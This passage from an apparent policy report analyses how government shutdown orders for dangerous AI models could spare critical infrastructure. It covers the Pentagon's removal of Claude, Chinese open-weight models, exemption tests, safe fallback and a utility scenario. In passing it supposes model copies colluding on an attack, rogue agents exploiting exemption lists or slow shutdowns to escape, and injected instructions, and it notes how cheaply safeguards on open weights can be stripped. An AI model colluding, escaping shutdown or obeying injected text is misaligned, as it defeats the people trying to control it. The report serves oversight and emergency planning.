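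However, all of it is voluntary, and it becomes harder to follow as vendors build AI into the equipment itself. The agencies say this is increasingly common and that some of these devices may need an internet connection to function. One of their examples is a model that predicts how a grid's frequency will change, which is a narrow task however the vendor advertises it. They also expect more devices whose AI can engineer and modify the controls. If a general-purpose model in a distant data centre did that work, a frontier shutdown would reach level 1.

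The agencies wrote before the much stronger models of 2026 came out, and fabricated answers may become a weaker reason to exclude language models as reliability improves. The agencies' other concerns will probably last longer. A control loop may need an answer faster than a large model can give one, engineers can't easily trace why the model gave a particular answer, and an attacker can hide instructions in the text it reads.

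### How long the Pentagon took to remove Claude

The best-documented case of removing a frontier model from important systems began with a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted explicit bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline for removing its products.

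A memo of 6 March then moved the department's deadline to 2 September, 180 days away. A nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Much of the time went on paperwork. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July.

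In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected that even beginning to move away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran would take more than a month, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

The March memo told officials to remove Anthropic's products from the most critical systems first, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). That order is sensible if the worry is sabotage through the model, but these are also the systems where removing a tool in a hurry is most dangerous. The memo allowed exemptions for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, but only the department's chief information officer could grant them, and each request needed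 a plan for reducing the risk.

Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies subcontract to one another and build on one another's products, so a customer may not know that an application sends its requests to Anthropic. Breaking Defense points out that taking an accurate inventory can be complex, even before anyone removes anything. The Air Force laboratory gave its contractors about three weeks to do it.

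On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the transition of classified work was about 90% complete. He told reporters that Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's main data and targeting software, had moved to other models "months ago". However, according to 吳, the BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if those operations used Claude outside Maven, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

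By 12 October the Pentagon had confirmed that it no longer used Anthropic's products. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said there had been no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has a commercial reason to say so, since Palantir sells customers the ability to switch models. A former defence official had told the BBC that such tools are not "plug and play" and that removing them after integration is painful. The missed dates fit the official's account better than Sankar's, although some of the delay was bureaucratic.

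The department kept using Claude during the seven months it took to prepare the replacements, so that figure measures an orderly changeover, not an emergency shutdown. A provider can withdraw a hosted model far faster, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026. In an emergency, users would lose the model first and have to manage without it while they looked for an alternative.

The Pentagon moved to replacement models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake. Having several suppliers protects a user when one of them fails or falls out with the government, but it offers much less protection against an order that covers every hosted frontier model. Of the replacements Sankar listed, only the open-weight ones could keep running on the user's own machines.

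### The House report on Chinese models

Some American companies already run open-weight models themselves. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on a seven-month investigation into models from China. They found that these Chinese models are widely used across the American economy and that much of the use is hard to track.

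In their foreword, the chairmen say only that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the warning that if the models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, those figures come from the experience with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment after a warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

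The companies' own evidence also suggests that replacing a model would take months at most. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but it could switch away from most other uses almost immediately, according to IANS.

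Whether a model's output goes to a person or to other programs probably matters more for a shutdown than the average level of dependence on models. A person who uses a model to draft text can switch to another model, or work without one, in an afternoon. When other programs need a model's answers in a certain form, engineers have to rebuild and retest those programs too. A utility might have twenty uses of the first kind and one of the second, and the harm from a sudden shutdown would depend on that one.

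The three companies in the investigation provide lodging, food delivery and coding tools, so their experience applies only loosely to a power grid. A grid operator would have to test a replacement more carefully, which could easily slow the work. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. This list would help responders in any emergency involving a model that vendors have built into other products.

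The comparison with Huawei helps the chairmen's case for American alternatives, but it is imperfect. Replacing a known model should be cheaper than replacing a radio, because software can be replaced without sending a crew up a tower. Finding the model may be harder, because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. The House Homeland Security Committee itself makes this second point.

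### Why a local copy escapes the provider's shutdown

A provider can cut off a control room's hosted assistant within moments, but it can't cut off an open-weight model that the operator runs on its own server, because that model doesn't use the developer's servers. The local assistant will keep working even if the developer closes its website, changes its licence or goes bankrupt. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models this way on servers in the United States. It has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them, and an order to Alibaba would not stop its copies.

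A copy of a model can run without the internet. IANS describes a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet.

A control room that runs an open-weight model locally can keep its assistant while hosted services are down, which is useful if the emergency doesn't involve that model. CISA and its partners encourage this independence by telling operators to ask whether a vendor's product can work on the premises without constant access to the vendor's cloud. But local copies also make a dangerous model harder to stop. Officials would have to contact every operator that had a copy, and some might not recognise the model under its new name.

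Open-weight models are also now close to the frontier in some fields. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding from September 2026 that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A utility that used such a model for its maintenance reports would have near-frontier hacking ability inside its own network, where an intruder might use it.

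An order to shut down a whole family of models would also shut down harmless copies. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions using a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An order to shut down every DeepSeek model would have interrupted ordinary businesses and left the attacker's own copy running.

### Is the line between narrow and general disappearing?

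This evidence could mean that the distinction between frontier models and infrastructure AI no longer holds in practice. General-purpose models now underlie products that look narrow, and a buyer may not know which model a product uses. Equipment vendors are adding AI that depends on outside servers. If System E becomes normal, a frontier shutdown will affect the grid, even if the minister who orders it believes the grid is exempt.

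The opposite reading is that most of these uses are advisory and operators can drop them. Staff at Diablo Canyon can search their documents another way, and DoorDash can replace most of its models at once. The models that CISA and its partners describe at the machinery level are mostly small and predictive, so an order to shut down frontier models would not affect them.

The second reading is closer to the evidence about equipment, but whether a model is "advisory" is a poor test of whether people can manage without it. Sankar told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If each planner worked ten eight-hour days, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, 1,000 times as much. Sankar says a person still makes the decisions, but without the software the same staff could not come close to that pace. These figures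 come from a vendor, but the conclusion would hold even if the real gain were a tenth as large.

The same thing can happen in a civilian service. One of Airbnb's Qwen models summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. If each missing summary costs an employee two extra minutes, losing the model adds about 8,300 hours of work a day, or more than 1,000 full shifts. Airbnb's customers could wait for an answer, but patients and people without power might not be able to, so the loss would be more serious for a hospital or utility that handled its messages this way.

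For System E, the answer depends on what the grid operator did after installing the assistant. If the control room kept the same number of people and they still practise with written procedures, stopping the assistant is an inconvenience. If the company cut a position from each shift because the assistant handled the routine alarms, the remaining staff could be overwhelmed on a bad night, even though the assistant never operated a breaker. In the break-even rule, the harm of stopping the assistant, *C*, would have risen without any change to the model.

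The American frontier bills, which select models mainly by computing power and revenue, contain no test of how many control rooms depend on one.

No public data shows how far this dependence has gone. There is no register of control rooms that use language models, and published accounts often omit which model a product contains and whether it runs on the premises. Pilots are announced, but operators have little reason to publicise a tool that they later abandoned or one that became indispensable. The most useful figures would show how often operators accept a model's recommendation without checking it, because an assistant whose advice they always follow effectively controls the equipment.

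## How could a shutdown order spare the systems people depend on?

There are four main ways to write an order that stops a dangerous model without stopping the waterworks. The order can name the models to stop, stop everything except listed systems, exempt any system that passes a test, or tell operators to replace dangerous models with older or weaker ones. Each takes preparation and gives somebody a reason to claim an exemption they shouldn't have.

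### Naming the models

The US government's order of June 2026 named two models, and Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that all its other models would stay available. Software that could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 could have kept running, and a waterworks that used neither model did not need to change anything.

An order that names specific models works only if people know where those models are running. The developer needs a list of every version and every company that hosts one, and each customer needs a list showing which model each of its products uses. After the June withdrawal, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to examine how far AI models were built into their tools and what they would need to keep operating through a disruption.

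This kind of order fails when nobody knows which model is responsible, as in the four days after the Hugging Face intrusion, or when a copy is running under another name. Developers have the most to gain from an exemption, and a developer could argue that a lightly retrained version is a new model. A large customer might also ask to keep a private copy because it is isolated. Isolation limits what the copy can reach, but the copy still has the same weights and any fault in them.

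### Stopping everything except a list

If the source of the emergency is unknown, an official may prefer to stop all AI apart from listed systems. Somebody has to compile that list beforehand, with each system's owner, location, model version and suppliers. The EU's designated "critical entities" would be a starting point, but they are organisations rather than individual systems, so exempting everything a hospital runs would also exempt the chatbot on its website.

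The most likely failure is that the list leaves out a system people depend on, such as a pump controller that a rural waterworks bought from a catalogue and never registered. A listed system can also stop because something it needs isn't listed. For example, System A, the demand forecaster, would be useless if its cloud company had to switch off the software that starts its servers. A rogue agent could also use the list to find machines to run on that officials had promised to leave on, so the list should be confidential and an exemption should end if there are signs of tampering.

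Almost every vendor would want to be on the exemption list, because staying on in an emergency is a good selling point. The maker of System E, the control-room assistant, could truthfully say that a power grid uses it. But exempting the assistant means leaving on the frontier model behind it, which may also run System F's agents.

It would be better to protect essential services than to exempt the AI products they use. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water. Existing continuity rules don't require them to be able to do this without AI. If they could, far fewer AI systems would need to be exempt from a shutdown.

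### Exempting by test

A shutdown order can use a test to exempt systems that nobody registered. The test could require that a system is small, does a single task, has no outside connection, and has an owner with a record of its starting model and training data. "Small" could mean less than 10¹⁸ FLOP of training compute, including the compute used to train any model it was built from.

| System | Small | Single task | No outside connection | Known origin |
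|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, demand forecaster | Yes | Yes | No, it needs weather and meter data | Yes, with good records |
| B, pump controller | Yes | Yes | Yes, once disconnected | Yes, with good records |
| C, genetic design model | No, if like Evo 2 | Arguable | No, if hosted | Yes |
| D, downloaded language model | No | No | Yes, once disconnected | Often unclear |
| E, control-room assistant | No | The product does, the model doesn't | No | Only if the vendor discloses it |
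| F, data centre of agents | No | No | No | Yes |

Only System B meets all four conditions. The forecaster probably should pass too, and the test could let it by allowing a connection that carries only fixed types of data, such as temperatures as input and a row of numbers as output. A small biological model on an isolated computer might meet every condition and still help someone design a pathogen, so biological tools need a separate rule.

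Operators would have to keep the records and practise running their equipment disconnected. A system's origin is likely to be the hardest condition to check. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) quotes Congressman Josh Gottheimer complaining that AI agents are loose in networks and nobody can "verify who built them". The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 15 September 2026, would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling such agents. Those standards would help with agents but wouldn't give a utility the history of its pump controller.

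Vendors would have an incentive to seek exemption by describing a general model as a single-task product, or by dividing a large system into parts that each look small. Perez criticises existing AI rules for often letting firms judge whether they have crossed a threshold, and letting operators exempt themselves has the same weakness. An outside engineer could check the claim before an emergency, when there is time to examine the system properly.

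### Safe fallback

The safe fallback proposal would require AI providers to prepare for their own shutdown, much as hospitals must have backup power. For each important use, the provider and customer would choose a substitute and test it before any emergency. The substitute could be an older, weaker model that people have more reason to trust, or a method that doesn't use AI.

Suppose a company uses a frontier model to watch its network for intruders, and the developer receives credible reports that copies of the model are planning an attack together. The developer notifies the company that it is switching to a fallback and routes the company's requests to an older model, with the instructions reworded to suit it. The older model will probably miss more intruders, so the company calls in human security staff, and the developer makes its own misuse detectors more sensitive. The frontier model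 comes back after engineers find and fix the fault.

Some of the technology for switching customers to an older model already exists, since Claude Fable 5 sent requests about certain dangerous subjects to a weaker model. Switching every customer at once is harder, because the host needs enough spare chips to run the older model, and those chips must be outside any building that officials have closed. The case for making this fallback compulsory is that a developer earns the revenue from keeping its best model on, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

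However, the older model may have the same fault. Anthropic argued in June that Opus 4.8 could also find the software vulnerability that had led to the government's order. If so, moving everybody to Opus 4.8 would not have removed that ability. Two models from one developer may also share training data, methods or starting weights, and evaluators who missed a hidden tendency in the new model could have missed it in the old one too.

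Or the older model may not be good enough. It might lose track of a long list of alarms during a storm, or give answers in a format that the customer's other software can't read.

Supporters of safe fallback can reply that the substitute only has to keep a minimum service going. A weaker model with the same bad tendency is also less able to act on it, and the customer can choose a substitute from another developer, with different starting weights. This is a good reply for System E, because its operators can check its summaries against the alarms. It is much less convincing for a model that operates equipment without supervision, where the substitute should be a fixed setting, conventional software or a person.

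Developers and customers may both make false claims about whether a system can safely fall back to an older model. A developer that sells both models has a reason to call the older one safe, while a customer who prefers the frontier model has a reason to say that no other model would work. A drill using recorded alarms would test both claims.

### Graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* includes a form of safe fallback. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring developers to have a graduated set of responses for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. A developer could:

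- slow the model down, or limit its users or computing power
- disable or restrict one of its capabilities
- suspend it
- shut it down
- move an operation that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

The middle of this range could be very useful. If the developer stopped the model from running code and using tools, System F's agents could no longer act through it, while System E could go on summarising alarms. That would suit a case where people were misusing the tools. If the model might be giving deliberately misleading answers, the developer would have to cut off the control room's access as well.

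But the Secretary would only have to *consider* requiring these measures. The bill itself requires four capabilities: stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the model down. An emergency order could perhaps require a switch to an earlier version as a "proportionate" action, but the developer might not have one ready.

The clause on critical infrastructure has a similar gap. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill doesn't repeat that duty for an emergency order. A sensible Secretary would weigh the disruption anyway. California's vetoed SB 1047 was clearer, as it would have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider the risk to infrastructure.

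The duties also fall on the developer, so nobody would have to check that a control room can work with the earlier version. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model. A developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary has five days to respond. If the Secretary doesn't respond, the request is denied. A utility should therefore plan for at least a week without the model.

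### Why the order of steps matters

Neither the Kill Switch bill nor SB 1047 specifies the order in which to apply its measures. Perez shows why this is a problem by comparing AI with process plants, such as refineries. A running plant holds material that may be hot, under pressure or reacting, so cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or leak that the operators were trying to prevent.

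Engineers design a plant's shutdown sequence in advance. Operators respond to an alarm first. If a reading still crosses a limit, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment serve as backups. American law assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators. Even when a court halts work at a dangerous workplace, the law allows for stopping it "in a safe and orderly manner".

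An AI agent may also have scheduled tasks or sent instructions that other programs will still carry out after it stops, and somebody has to find and cancel them.

Unlike chemicals, a rogue agent might use a slow shutdown to escape, so the dangerous model should stop at once. The careful sequence should apply to the systems around it. Anything that runs on the dangerous model, like System E, needs a fallback that is ready immediately.

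A system also has to stay safe after it is stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes. Later that night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The air brakes slowly leaked, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A pumping station could fail in a similar way if a shutdown left its pumps running at a fixed speed that was adequate in the afternoon but left the tank empty by evening.

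The Federal Aviation Administration's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 is a good model for the restart. The agency let planes already in the air land, and it set no return date in the original order. It later lifted the ban on condition that operators made specified corrections to each aircraft before it flew again. It didn't make the return depend on completing the accident investigation.

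The two Anthropic models returned to service in much the same way, in stages and after the government had validated the company's fix, but no law required this. None of the AI instruments that Perez surveyed establishes who may authorise a restart or on what evidence, so an emergency order needs to specify both.

### A utility receives an order to stop one developer's models

A hypothetical regional utility supplies electricity and water. Its customers use 2 gigawatts of electricity, and each of its twelve pumping stations has a tank that holds eight hours' supply of water. The utility uses a demand forecaster (System A), pump controllers (System B), a downloaded language model for maintenance reports (System D) and a control-room assistant (System E).

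At 2 pm on a January weekday, the government orders one developer to stop its frontier models. System E runs on one of them. The utility has an up-to-date inventory and has practised for this.

- **2 pm.** System E stops answering. The operators turn to their written procedures, and the supervisor calls in an extra person. An engineer phones the emergency office, using a number from the utility's own files, to check that the order is real. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrative privileges because a stranger had copied its owner's display name.
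- **2:15 pm.** The inventory shows that a vendor's agent, which ran on the suspect model, has an account for adjusting the pumps each night. The engineer cancels the account and disconnects all twelve controllers from outside networks. The pumps keep running.
- **2:45 pm.** The suspect model also cleaned the weather data for System A. The engineer switches the forecaster to the weather service's own feed and leaves it on. System D's computer comes off the network too, though staff can still use it.
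- **3 to 6 pm.** Engineers look for anything the agent left behind. They delete a pump schedule that it had queued for 11 pm, then compare each controller's program and settings with an approved copy. They find altered settings on two controllers and restore the approved ones. They also rerun the latest demand forecast and compare it with the meters.
- **6 pm.** System D is the first to return to normal. Its records show that it came from another developer and did not learn from the suspect model's outputs, and it has no tools, so its computer goes back on the network.
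- **10 am the next day.** System E returns, using an older model from a different developer that the utility tested last autumn. At first it only summarises alarms and suggests no actions.

The vendor's remote access to the pumps comes back last, after the authorities confirm that the threat is over. The pumps can run without it, and it is the most direct route from an outside model to physical equipment.

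### The same utility under an order to stop "all AI"

Now suppose the order tells everyone to stop "all AI" immediately, using the general US definition, which covers all four systems. Systems D and E shut down, and the utility can't use an older model in the control room because that is AI too. Any security software that uses machine learning to spot intruders must also stop, at a time when an intrusion is unusually likely.

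System A is fairly cheap to replace. If forecast errors and prices are the same as in the earlier national example, the utility needs another 60 megawatts in reserve, which costs about $50,000 a day.

The pumps are the main problem. Suppose that stopping a controller also stops its pumps until a crew sets a fixed speed by hand. The utility has two crews with six stations each, and each station takes 45 minutes, including travel. If the crews start at 2 pm, they finish at 6:30 pm. But the tanks are only half full at 2 pm, so any tank that gets no water is empty by 6 pm. If the utility stops every controller at 2 pm, as the word "immediately" requires, the tanks at the last two stations run dry half an hour before their pumps restart.

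If each controller keeps running until a crew arrives, no station is without its pumps for more than 45 minutes. Complying this way would avoid the shortage but take the utility four and a half hours, so the order should explicitly allow that much time. Crews would then have to adjust the pump speeds day and night as demand changed, until the controllers were turned back on.

If 10,000 operators asked for exemptions from a shutdown order and 50 officials each decided six cases an hour, the last operator would wait about 33 hours. A utility's controllers should be switched back on first because people depend on them most, but the utility's request might wait behind thousands of less urgent ones.

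| System | Order to stop one developer's models | Order to stop "all AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A, demand forecaster | Keeps running on a direct weather feed | Stops, at a cost of about $50,000 a day |
| B, pump controllers | Keep running, disconnected from outside networks | Stop, and two stations may run dry |
| D, downloaded language model | Off the network for about three hours | Stops until officials lift the order or exempt it |
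| E, control-room assistant | Returns the next morning on another model | Stops, with no AI replacement |

The broader order would stop a product even if the utility didn't know it contained the suspect model, while the narrower order might miss a local copy. This advantage matters more at a utility with no inventory, which would struggle to follow the narrower order properly.

A blanket shutdown order would also be easier to challenge in court. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US federal judge blocked a six-month halt to deepwater drilling as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The judge objected that the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government soon issued a second halt with the same effect, but in an AI emergency there may not be time for a second attempt.

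Stopping the controllers also doesn't undo the changes the agent made to them. If the crews are too busy setting pump speeds to check the software, the altered settings will still be there when the controllers restart.
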